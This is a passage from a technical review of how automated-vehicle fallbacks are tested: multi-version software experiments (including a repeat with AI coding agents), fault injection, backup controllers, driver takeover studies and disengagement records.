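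The July guidance counts it as a failure if a vehicle does not reach a safe state as the manufacturer's safety case describes. If the safety case accepts a stop in the lane, such a stop is not a failure under this test, even if the location turns out to be dangerous for the traffic there. This gap in reporting is more serious because monitoring after sale is supposed to correct mistaken safety cases.

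A British paper found that some requirements in the new text have no matching provision for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. Japan raised a different problem, with systems in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decision. Their limited transparency makes it hard to find the cause of an accident, and presumably also to show in advance how they will respond to a fault.

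The choice between a fixed number and an argument can differ for each part of the sequence. Drivers' eyesight and reactions are much the same in any car, so a common minimum for warnings and takeover time is reasonable, and it saves people from learning a different pattern in every hire car. The best place to stop depends on the vehicle, the road and the fault, so an argument suits that decision better than a number. The amendments on takeovers would move the 2026 rules partly in this direction. They specify the kinds of warning signal, but refer to "the time available for transition", whereas UN Regulation 157 sets a fixed ten seconds.

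## Laboratory tests with injected faults and backup controllers

A manufacturer who claims in a safety case that a car can survive a computer failure needs evidence, and the most direct way to get it is to make the computer fail on purpose. The best-known early experiment on redundant software instead relied on faults that its programmers had introduced by accident.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

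Some systems run several versions of a program and choose the output by vote. Engineers who built them often assumed that separately written versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave students at two American universities the same specification and told them not to discuss it with one another. The program had to read simulated radar points and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests, and then all of them ran on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from those of a well-tested reference program.

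The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst was wrong on just under 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson compared this count with what independence predicts:

*z* = (*K* − *nP*) ÷ √(*nP*(1 − *P*))

Here *K* is the number of inputs on which two or more programs failed, *n* is the million inputs, and *P* is the probability that two or more independent programs would fail on the same input. A *z* above 2.33 is enough to reject independence with 99% confidence, and the experiment gave 100.51. That value implies that independent programs would be expected to fail together on about 126 inputs, a tenth of the number observed.

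About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. One of these programs failed 231 times, including all 37 times that another did.

Voting still made the software roughly 19 times more reliable. By their counts, a single program failed on about 702 of the million inputs on average, and a majority vote among three programs failed on about 37. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about one input, an improvement by a factor of more than 600.

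### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of the method, and three of his former students objected that the experiment had measured casual programming by students. They called 200 acceptance tests far too few for life-critical software and thought a six-page specification left little room for different designs. In UCLA's own experiment, with six programs in six languages, the team removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them.

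In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the 200 tests were only a screen, since the students had already tested their own programs. They argued that UCLA's 64-page specification was long because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left less room for diversity. They also objected to counting identical faults, because a voter compares outputs, and many of the coincident failures in their own experiment came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in entirely different parts of the programs. They could find no sign that the UCLA team had tested for independence. They also wrote that a NASA-led study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, had run the same analysis on 20 programs from four universities and reached their conclusion.

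Mark Joseph, one of the former students, also objected that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if the failed versions agree on it. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which gives no answer has failed too. That is true of an aircraft in flight, but Joseph's objection has some merit for a machine that can safely stop, because three conflicting answers are a useful warning.

On independence the reply is convincing. Whether a stricter development process would reduce the overlap remained open, because nobody had run a controlled comparison.

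### The experiment repeated with AI coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They tried 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests.

| | Students' programs | AI agents' programs |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
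| Inputs on which two or more should fail, if independent | about 126 | about 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more did fail | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures of a vote among three | about 37 | 131 |

The agents' programs failed together on fewer inputs than the students' did, yet voting reduced their failures only by a factor of three. This seems to be because more of the agents' programs shared each failure. The averages imply that when at least two programs failed on an input, about 31% of the possible trios of agents' programs failed, compared with 3% of the students' trios. The benefit of voting also varied widely between trios. About two-thirds never failed, but a designer would not know beforehand which ones.

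Ron and colleagues reused the specification from the original experiment, and they trace many of the shared failures to its hard or ambiguous parts. Knight and Leveson had thought that none of their common faults came from ambiguity. Whatever the cause, the failures overlapped across different agents and programming languages, so buying models from several companies would not have made the failures independent.

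### Putting faults in on purpose

In fault injection, engineers insert faults deliberately, whereas Knight and Leveson could study only the mistakes the students happened to make. The engineers have to decide what to corrupt, when to corrupt it and which outcomes count as dangerous.

Testers can inject faults at several levels. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a test bench that flips single bits in the registers of a car's processors, delays the time stamps on its sensor data and shifts the recorded positions of its sensors. The effect of a bit flip depends heavily on which bit it changes. In the usual 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the last bit of the number 0.5 changes it by 0.00000006, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

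The timing of a fault also matters, since a wrong steering command does less harm on an empty straight road than in a bend. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* (2026) describes a search for the most damaging bits to flip, and the most damaging moment to flip them, in the neural network of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Each simulated drive lasts 60 seconds, and the simulator records collisions and departures from the lane.

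A fault can last for an instant, come and go, or stay until someone repairs it. A monitor that acts after three bad readings in a row will catch a dead lidar, but it could indefinitely miss a loose connector that spoils every second reading. A test that injects only permanent faults would not reveal this weakness.

### Errors between perception and control

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues injected faults into what a simulated car's perception system reports to the part that plans and steers, regardless of which sensor or network might cause such errors. They ran 18,356 simulations of a self-driving car crossing an intersection without traffic lights while other vehicles crossed its path. Perception worked normally in 8,695 runs and contained one of six kinds of error in the other 9,661. They recorded collisions and the smallest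 distance to another vehicle, because collision counts leave out near misses, which also show a loss of safety.

Five of the six errors significantly raised the odds of a collision: missed objects, blind regions, objects reported in the wrong direction, late information and phantom objects. The sixth, a linear drift in reported positions, brought the car closer to other vehicles but did not significantly raise those odds.

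The result for phantom objects is perhaps the most useful one here. When a car is in the path of crossing traffic, braking for a phantom object can presumably cause the collision that braking is meant to prevent. A designer might overlook this risk by assuming that false detections are harmless, and a test that injected only missed objects would not have revealed it.

Nascimento and colleagues bypass the sensors, so their results apply to many kinds of car but don't show how often a dirty lens or a failing chip would produce each error. The simulations also cover only one kind of intersection.

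### A pushed pendulum and a thrown box

These experiments measure how much harm a fault does. To test a backup controller, researchers inject a fault and check whether the backup prevents the harm. Nesti and colleagues did this on two physical machines, the balanced pendulum and the small rover whose Simplex controllers were described earlier.

For the pendulum, the disturbance was a strong push while the neural network was in control. The pole moved towards instability, the monitor switched to the backup, the backup steadied the pole, and the network took over again. The paper presents this as a sample run and does not report how many pushes were made, how often the pole fell, or any runs with the monitor switched off. The network had learned during training to withstand small pushes, so it is hard to judge how often the backup was needed.

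Over 10,000 samples, a full cycle through the neural network and back took at most 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds the control loop allows. That leaves almost no slack, which is a good reason for the monitor to check that the network's output is fresh.

The rover drove along a corridor about 20 metres long and 2 metres wide. Its monitor limited the speed to 1.5 m/s and then 1 m/s as the rover neared an obstacle, and ordered a stop if it came closer still. Nesti and colleagues first sent the rover at a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s to check that the distances set for slowing and stopping were long enough. Then they threw a cardboard box in front of it, and the monitor ordered a stop within one lidar cycle of 100 milliseconds. Finally, they simulated an attacker who doubled the speed commands from the neural network. The rover weaved and the monitor repeatedly slowed it, but it reached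 the end of the corridor without an emergency stop.

None of the runs shown ended in a collision, but again there is no failure rate and no comparison without the monitor. The researchers kept the safety zones at the sides small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in such a narrow corridor. They justified this by pointing to the neural network's normal speed limit of 1 m/s. The simulated attack removed that limit, so the successful run at double speed is weaker evidence for the side zones than it looks.

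### An obstacle that the neural network cannot see

Bansal and colleagues compared their designs more systematically, though only in the driving simulator CARLA. They ran their lidar-based safety layer alongside a neural network called TransFuser++. To simulate the network missing an obstacle, they recorded its driving commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They tested each of three designs in ten runs with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten with it in a neighbouring lane, all in daylight and without other traffic.

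| Design | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Collisions, obstacle in next lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane | Average time when completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Safety layer without lane estimates | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Safety layer with lane estimates | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Both versions of the safety layer prevented every collision, but the simpler version stopped nine times out of ten for an obstacle that was not in the way. The version that used the network's lane estimates mostly released the accelerator instead of braking, and it stopped needlessly three times out of ten. Its runs still took nearly 50% longer than those of the unprotected network. The two times of about 15 seconds are not closely comparable because the first comes from a single completed run.

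The unprotected network's ten collisions resulted from the set-up, in which the car replayed commands from an empty road and so was bound to hit anything in its lane. They do not measure how often TransFuser++ overlooks obstacles. The experiment also assumed that the lane estimates were correct, so it did not test the case in which using them adds risk, which is when both detectors fail together.

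With the obstacle in the lane, no design completed the route, partly because the researchers ended each run once the car had stopped. They used a second simulator, nuPlan, to test whether the car could drive around the obstacle if the safety layer reported the obstacle's position to the planner. The car completed 29 of 39 runs. The method works only if the planner starts the lane change before the car gets so close that the safety layer has to brake. TransFuser++ can't accept these position reports, so no single car has yet used communication in both directions.

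### From chosen faults to real roads

Ten runs without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true collision rate of up to about 26%, even if the runs were independent draws from real traffic. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 runs without a collision. A simulator can easily produce more runs, but they only make the estimate more precise for the faults and roads that someone programmed.

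A simple sum shows why that matters:

dangerous failures per hour = (rate of tested faults × share that the backup misses) + rate of dangerous faults that nobody tested

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a car overlooks a critical obstacle once in 1,000 hours and its backup fails to handle 1% of these cases. This causes one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Suppose also that unanticipated faults, which the backup does nothing to prevent or handle, cause two more in the same period. Making the backup ten times better then reduces the total from 3 to 2.1. Fault injection measures the backup's failure rate quite well. The rates of the two kinds of fault need other sources, and the rate of unanticipated faults can't be estimated from a list of known ones.

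Testing a complete system under realistic conditions takes far too long to verify the strictest reliability requirements, although in principle it would capture everything, including unknown faults. Knight and Leveson cite a limit of one failure in a billion hours for critical systems on airliners. To demonstrate that with 95% confidence, a test would have to run for about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine and 340 years on a thousand. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing cannot establish such reliability for any software, redundant or not. They add that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at that level, so multiplying the small failure rates of separate versions doesn't solve the problem.

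## Experiments on people asked to take back control

Engineers test a backup controller by injecting faults. Researchers test a human backup in much the same way, by putting someone in a simulator and measuring what happens when the automation disengages. People respond far less consistently than a braking algorithm, for reasons a psychologist had explained long before anyone could buy an automated car.

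### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is a paper about chemical plants and similar processes. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the machine and steps in when it can't handle a situation. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

An experienced operator can move a process to a new operating level with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so someone who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a novice again. Operators also tend to have to take over when the process is behaving abnormally, which requires more skill than usual.

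The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Under UN Regulation 157, a driver gets at least ten seconds to take back control. A road is easier to take in than a plant, but a driver who looks up from a film still doesn't know whether a motorcycle is in the blind spot.

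Telling operators to keep watching doesn't ensure that they stay attentive. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because they can copy down a reading without taking it in.

Bainbridge warned that an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. She therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", and thought designers should not aim for graceful degradation in computers. Her warning applies directly to fail-degraded designs, such as a steering system that carries on with one weak motor. Carrying on is safer for the next few minutes, but the driver may not notice that anything has changed. The car can avoid this problem by continuing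 to steer and alerting the driver to the fault at once.

She advised automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and cheap. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must also be automatic, and if nobody can make it reliable enough, the plant should not be built. For slower failures, operators can gain time with well-practised responses, but they need frequent training in a realistic simulator. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice from real failures. Private car owners normally get no such training.

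### Automation that helps until it fails

Bainbridge argued mostly from experience and a handful of earlier studies. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris ran a more direct test in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Their participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with varying amounts of help from an expert system, which then broke down. People who had used full automation took longer to decide for themselves. They still perceived the relevant information but understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to passively following the system's answers instead of working on the problem. Researchers call the resulting difficulty the out-of-the-loop problem.

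How well people recover from a failure depends partly on which part of the task the machine had taken over. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) describes an experiment in which 30 people took part and recovered less well when the automation had been carrying out the actions itself.

Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments of this kind in a meta-analysis. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and calculated how well this order matched the order of the results, on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). More automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked (0.51) and worse performance after it failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). The losses seemed most likely once a system not only analysed information but also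 selected actions.

The result for breakdowns is the less certain of the two. Its p-value was 0.031 in a one-tailed test, which can detect an effect only in the expected direction. A test for an effect in either direction would give about 0.06.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, also object that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students. Of those four, only the one with air traffic controllers measured the return to manual work, and it found no effect. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment, licensed nuclear operators were more aware of the situation with more automation. They conclude that such models offer little help in designing complex workplaces.

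This objection is strong for nuclear plants but weaker for cars, because most drivers have not been trained for automation failures and in that respect are closer to the students than to the licensed operators.

One of the four experiments with experienced participants also gives some support to the theory. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had commercial pilots deal with ice on a simulated aircraft, some of them with a decision aid. Pilots with the aid did better than pilots without it when its information was correct, but worse when it was wrong. The harm was greatest when the aid told them what to do instead of describing the state of the aircraft. The meta-analysis scored this experiment only for normal operation, presumably because the aid gave wrong information but never stopped working.

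Automation can also draw attention away from tasks it does not perform. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (Hancock, 2014), 12 professional pilots performed tracking, monitoring and targeting tasks in a flight simulation where only targeting was automated. They responded more slowly to the monitoring task when targeting was fully automated than when it was partly automated, although they had less to do.

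### A typical takeover experiment

Most experiments on drivers measure how long a distracted person needs to start driving again. The set-up in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) is typical. The 57 participants each sat in a stationary simulator with three screens while the car drove itself along a two-lane motorway at 100 km/h. As a distraction, they watched a blue box change position on a display and, in the hardest version, pressed a button whenever it returned to where it had been two steps earlier.

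After 30 to 60 seconds, the car beeped three times and displayed "Please Take Over!" A crash blocked the lane seven seconds ahead, about 194 metres at that speed. The driver had to drop the task, take control, pass the crash in the left lane, return to the right lane and hand control back to the car. Each driver did this nine times, with three traffic densities and three difficulty levels of the box task, and nobody crashed.

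Researchers often measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input, defined as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. Others measure it up to when the driver puts their hands back on the wheel or presses a button, so two papers can report different takeover times for the same behaviour.

### How drivers use the time they get

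In the best-known comparison of time budgets, *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers at 120 km/h either five or seven seconds before the car reached the limit of its automation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, lists the results alongside those of Dogan and colleagues (2021), Shahini and colleagues (2023) and Wu and colleagues (2024). The last column is the time budget minus the average takeover time.

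| Experiment | Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and colleagues | 5 s | 2.10 s | 2.90 s |
| | 7 s | 2.89 s | 4.11 s |
| Dogan and colleagues | 4 s | 2.28 s | 1.72 s |
| | 8 s | 2.80 s | 5.20 s |
| Shahini and colleagues | 5 s | 2.05 s | 2.95 s |
| | 8 s | 2.45 s | 5.55 s |
| | 10 s | 2.60 s | 7.40 s |
| Wu and colleagues | 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| | 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
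| | 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| | 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

Gold's drivers, when given two extra seconds, responded 0.8 seconds later, which left them 1.2 more seconds to avoid the hazard. The average takeover time therefore depends partly on the deadline, and a short one is not necessarily good, because drivers under time pressure are more likely to overreact. Many later experiments adopted the seven-second time budget, even though Gold and colleagues had found that drivers given seven seconds still had low awareness of the situation.

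Dense traffic can delay drivers more than a distraction does. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), younger drivers without a second task took an average of 2.6 seconds to take back control in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation added at most 0.4 seconds. Older drivers were about as fast as younger ones in that experiment, but Li and colleagues (2018) found that older drivers took 4.3 seconds and younger drivers 3.6.

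*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Individual drivers must vary even more, since each of those figures is an average. Most experiments include a hazard that hurries the driver. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017) removed the urgency, takeover times reportedly ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

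### Why the slowest drivers matter most

The average takeover time is a poor guide to whether a time budget is long enough, because a driver who takes one second doesn't make up for another who takes fifteen. Takeover times are also skewed, since they can't fall below zero but some people take several times as long as the typical driver.

A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, is a simple way to describe this. With a median *m* and a spread σ, the share of drivers slower than a time *t* is

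share = 1 − Φ(ln(*t* ÷ *m*) ÷ σ)

where Φ is the cumulative function of the standard bell curve. Suppose, with invented values, that the median is 3 seconds and σ is 0.6. For *t* = 7, the logarithm of 7 ÷ 3 is 0.85, which divided by 0.6 gives 1.41, and about 8% of a bell curve lies above that.

| Time since the takeover request | Drivers who have not yet responded |
|---|---|
| 3 s | 50% |
| 5 s | 20% |
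| 7 s | 8% |
| 10 s | 2% |
| 15 s | 0.4% |
| 20 s | 0.08% |

Drivers in this example take 3.6 seconds to respond on average, but in about 2,200 of every 100,000 requests, the driver would not have responded within the ten seconds allowed. An engineer who assumed a normal distribution with the same average and standard deviation would expect only about 340.

These late responses need not cause crashes, because the car can carry out its minimal risk manoeuvre. But like spurious trips, they increase the number of risky stops.

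Drivers also need time after their first input. If it takes two more seconds to steer around an obstacle, a driver with a seven-second budget has to respond within five. In the example, 20% of drivers would respond too late, instead of 8%.

Reducing the spread of response times can help more than making the typical driver faster. If a better alarm cut the median from 3 to 2.5 seconds and left σ at 0.6, the share of drivers taking more than ten seconds would fall to about 1%. If the median stayed at 3 seconds but σ fell to 0.45, the share would fall to 0.4%. A camera that detects drowsy drivers and wakes them before a takeover is needed might reduce σ, since it would mainly help the slowest drivers.

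The calculation is only as accurate as the value used for σ, which probably changes with the situation. People hurry when they see a reason to, so an engineer can't use a distribution from an experiment with no urgency to predict how quickly they will take over when an obstacle is seven seconds away.

### The first input and regained understanding

A driver's first steering movement is weak evidence that the driver understands the traffic. The review by Liang and colleagues mentions two studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready to drive hardly changed between scenarios. Drivers may put their hands back on the wheel largely by reflex, which would explain why they take about as long in easy situations as in difficult ones.

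Researchers therefore also measure the quality of the takeover. Common measures are the hardest braking, the largest steering angle and the minimum time to collision, which is the fewest seconds the car was from a crash at any point, assuming it held its speed and course. Any one of these can be misleading. A driver who brakes as hard as possible when the alarm sounds has a short takeover time and stays well clear of the obstacle, but may be hit from behind.

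In the experiment with the blue box, denser traffic made all the measures worse. Drivers braked harder, steered more sharply, came closer to a collision, felt more at risk, were less satisfied with their driving and wanted more time. A harder version of the box task also brought drivers closer to a collision, but it did not significantly change their braking, their steering or how short of time they felt. A carmaker that relied on drivers' sense of whether they had enough time could miss this loss of safety.

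Liang and colleagues also cite earlier work on tired drivers and dense traffic. Feldhütter and colleagues found that, with a five-second budget, tired drivers braked harder than alert ones, more often chose an unsuitable path or first reaction, and ran a greater risk of crashing. Jin and colleagues found that dense traffic made drivers brake and accelerate more abruptly with both seven- and ten-second budgets.

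### Adaptive time budgets

If takeover times differ so much, a fixed budget will be too short for some drivers and needlessly long for others. The review by Liang and colleagues proposes that the car predict how long its driver will need and set the budget accordingly:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time for the manoeuvre plus a margin for comfort and prediction errors. In ten of the reviewed experiments, the recommended budgets exceeded typical takeover times by an average of six seconds. The takeover times averaged 2.65 seconds, so most of a good budget would come after the driver's first input.

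An invented example shows how predicting each driver's takeover time could help. With the log-normal distribution from before, a fixed budget of about 12 seconds is needed for 99% of drivers to respond in time. Suppose the car's prediction accounts for half the variance in the logarithms of takeover times. The remaining σ is then 0.42, and each driver has a 99% chance of responding in time if the car allows 2.7 times their predicted median. A driver predicted to need 3 seconds would get 8, and one predicted to need 6 would get 16. With the fixed 12 seconds, the slower driver would be late about 5% of the time, so the risk would be concentrated on slow drivers.

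The review also proposes that takeover outcomes improve as the time budget grows beyond the predicted takeover time, then level off and eventually decline, forming an inverted U. Liang and colleagues present this as a hypothesis for others to measure, and only the improvement has solid support. Outcomes might decline because drivers may dismiss an early request as a false alarm or return to what they were doing. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite in their own study, drivers preferred seven seconds between a first and a second warning, and with nine they paid more attention to their other task. But Yin and Pan (2020) found that elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. The proposed outcome also combines safety with comfort and efficiency, so it could decline without more crashes.

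A fail-safe design favours a long time budget, because a request that comes too late leaves the driver with no time to recover. An early request may annoy the driver, but the car can repeat it more urgently.

Liang and colleagues used a simulator to look for the right buffer, the time a driver has left after their first input. Performance levelled off at a buffer of five to six seconds. But every driver had the same seven-second budget, so the buffer was seven seconds minus the takeover time, and the drivers with a long buffer were those who had responded quickly. They may have done better because they were more alert or more skilled, or because the traffic was light, and not because they had more time. An experiment would have to vary the budget to separate these explanations.

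After each takeover, the drivers said how much more or less time they would have liked. Most wanted more than seven seconds, and slower drivers wanted more time. From these answers, Liang and colleagues derived a rule that adds 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of up to 3 seconds and 5.30 seconds to a longer one. Oddly, a driver predicted to need 3.0 seconds therefore gets 9.35, while one predicted to need 3.1 gets only 8.40, a drop that a smooth formula would avoid.

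The rule's budgets had a 13% smaller average error than a fixed seven seconds when compared with the drivers' stated preferences. That gain is modest, and the comparison was easy because the rule came from the same drivers' preferences and most of them had already said that seven seconds was too short. A fixed budget of nine seconds might have done as well. Nobody drove with the adaptive budget, so the experiment can't show whether it makes takeovers safer.

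An adaptive budget also works only when the timing of the takeover request is flexible, which it isn't if a power supply fails or another vehicle cuts in. Liang and colleagues therefore intend their scheme mainly for situations that are not time-critical. In time-critical situations, designers can best help a driver who is slow to take over by giving the car enough working hardware to keep driving for longer.

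### What simulators leave out

Participants in a simulator know that a takeover request is coming. In the experiment with the blue box, participants got nine requests in one session, each within a minute, after a practice drive. A car owner might get one after an hour of quiet motorway driving and not get another for months. Random timing and a varied order of scenarios reduce the effects of practice but don't recreate that surprise.

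In these experiments, drivers also rarely choose their own distraction. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks*, had 32 people in a simulator either do a single assigned task or switch freely among several. When drivers could choose, their median trust in the car rose from 71 to 78 out of 100, and their median rating of their own readiness to take over fell from 62 to 52. In at least half of the free-choice trials, the driver did not look at the traffic once in the 20 seconds before the request to take over.

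Letting drivers choose their own tasks also changed how absorption in a task related to the takeover that followed. Absorption was more closely linked to abrupt turning when drivers chose, and its relation to collisions differed as well. Its relation to reaction time did not differ significantly, so an experiment that recorded only reaction times would have missed the change. The exact pattern needs confirmation, since one effect reported as significant, on accelerator use, has a confidence interval that includes zero.

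The slowest drivers are the hardest to study. The 57 participants in the box experiment produced 513 takeovers in total. If one takeover in a thousand is dangerously slow, an experiment needs about 3,000 independent takeovers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one slow case. Ethics committees would also hesitate to let a very tired person drive a real car towards an obstacle, so road tests are especially unlikely to include the most worrying drivers.

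These differences can bias the results in either direction. Drivers who expect a request probably respond faster than they would in daily life, while the lack of real danger may make them slower. Researchers therefore can't correct simulator times by a fixed percentage. Liang and colleagues note in their review that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. However, a test driver paid to watch the road is a poor substitute for an owner watching a film.

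## Service records of takeovers and automatic recoveries

Takeovers also happen every day on ordinary roads, and some cars record them. Aircraft and spacecraft that recover automatically leave records too. To judge a fallback from such records, an engineer needs to know how often it worked, failed and activated needlessly, and over how many hours of use. Most records include only some of these figures.

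### Drivers who step in unasked

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents ADAS-TO, a dataset of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models. The recordings come from cars fitted with software based on openpilot. In about a third of the clips openpilot was driving, and in the rest it only logged data while the car's factory system drove. Each clip runs from ten seconds before the assistance disengaged to ten seconds after.

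About 60% of these takeovers were routine, with the driver turning, changing lanes or stopping at something like a red light. Wang and Zhou set those aside and analysed 6,206 in which the car stayed in its lane or followed another vehicle. The sorting is somewhat uncertain, because when the team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the first labels, only 79% of the labels matched.

These are mostly level 2 systems, so drivers usually take over without a request, and the dataset can't provide takeover times measured from one, as simulator studies do. Wang and Zhou instead measured from the moment of disengagement. In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act before that moment, but the median lead was only 0.08 seconds. Pressing the brake commonly switches the assistance off, so this order partly reflects how the cars work and is weak evidence that drivers anticipated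 a problem.

In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the assistance disengaged. The minimum time to collision was lower in the next five seconds than in the previous five in 78.5% of them. This sounds as if handing over control made matters worse, but a simple calculation shows why it need not. Time to collision is the gap *s* divided by the closing speed *c*, and it starts to rise only when the car slows, relative to the vehicle ahead, by more than

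*c*² ÷ *s*

In an invented example, a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 5 m/s give a time to collision of 6 seconds. At a constant closing speed, that time falls by a second every second, and it keeps falling until the relative deceleration exceeds 0.83 m/s². A driver who touched the brake 0.08 seconds ago is probably not braking that hard yet, so the time to collision will often fall further even when the driver reacts promptly. Wang and Zhou also point out that they can't tell from their data what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on.

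The time taken to resolve each conflict is more informative. Wang and Zhou counted a conflict as resolved once the time to collision had returned to its earlier level, or the car had stopped closing in, for at least a second. They estimated that half of the conflicts took longer than about 2.1 seconds to resolve, and that a quarter were still unresolved after five seconds.

Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 of the most critical cases, selected for signs such as very hard braking or a short time to collision. In 323 of them, the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path. In 97 of those, the vehicle was visible in the video but missing, late or inconsistent in the recorded signals. The recordings don't show whether a sensor, the tracking software or something else was at fault. These 97 cases look like the kind of perception error that a backup controller using the same sensors could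 not catch. A person with a separate view of the road intervened in them.

Drivers seem to step in when the car brakes later than a person would. Wang and Zhou fitted a braking model to what drivers did after takeovers, then used it to predict how a person would have driven in the seconds before. The more the assisted car's approach exceeded the prediction, the more likely a takeover became. But this effect improved forecasts only slightly, raising their accuracy from 0.756 to 0.765 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

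ADAS-TO provides little evidence about level 3 drivers, who may have stopped watching the road. Its clips are centered on disengagements, so it omits cases in which a driver overlooked a hazard and did nothing, unless the system switched itself off. Researchers also cannot tell which takeovers were unnecessary. The dataset excludes the uneventful hours between takeovers, so it cannot be used to calculate an hourly takeover rate. Some drivers contributed far more clips than others.

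### Test drivers in California

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report their disengagements each year. Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi (2019), in *"Human" Problems in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, used these reports to study how test drivers responded. Liang and colleagues report that the study covered 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, whose average response times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. They calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in simulator studies. Because this is near the bottom of the range, most of the cases must have come from manufacturers whose drivers responded quickly.

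Test drivers are paid to expect problems, which probably explains much of why they react so quickly. The reaction times also come from the manufacturers' own reports, and only early versions of the reports had to include them, according to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019). An average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers took.

Takeovers also differ in who starts them. Google's first report, which ran from late 2014 to November 2015, listed 341 disengagements, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Aren't Ready Yet*. Of these, 272 involved a failure of the technology and 69 were the driver's choice, and the average response time was 0.84 seconds. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) found that drivers started an average of 86% of disengagements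 in the reports for 2022 and 2023. A response time would mean something different when a driver takes over without a request, because the driver has no request to react to.

California's record includes some data on miles driven, and Google had one disengagement per 1,244 miles. But a falling rate could mean that the software improved, that the company chose easier roads or that its drivers became more tolerant. The Department of Transportation notes that some drivers disengaged as a precaution and that testers gave distinct descriptions in only 4% of the reports. Most needless takeovers therefore can't be distinguished from necessary ones.

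### A fighter jet that pulls itself up

Control can also pass from a person to a machine, as with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in fighter jets. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground.

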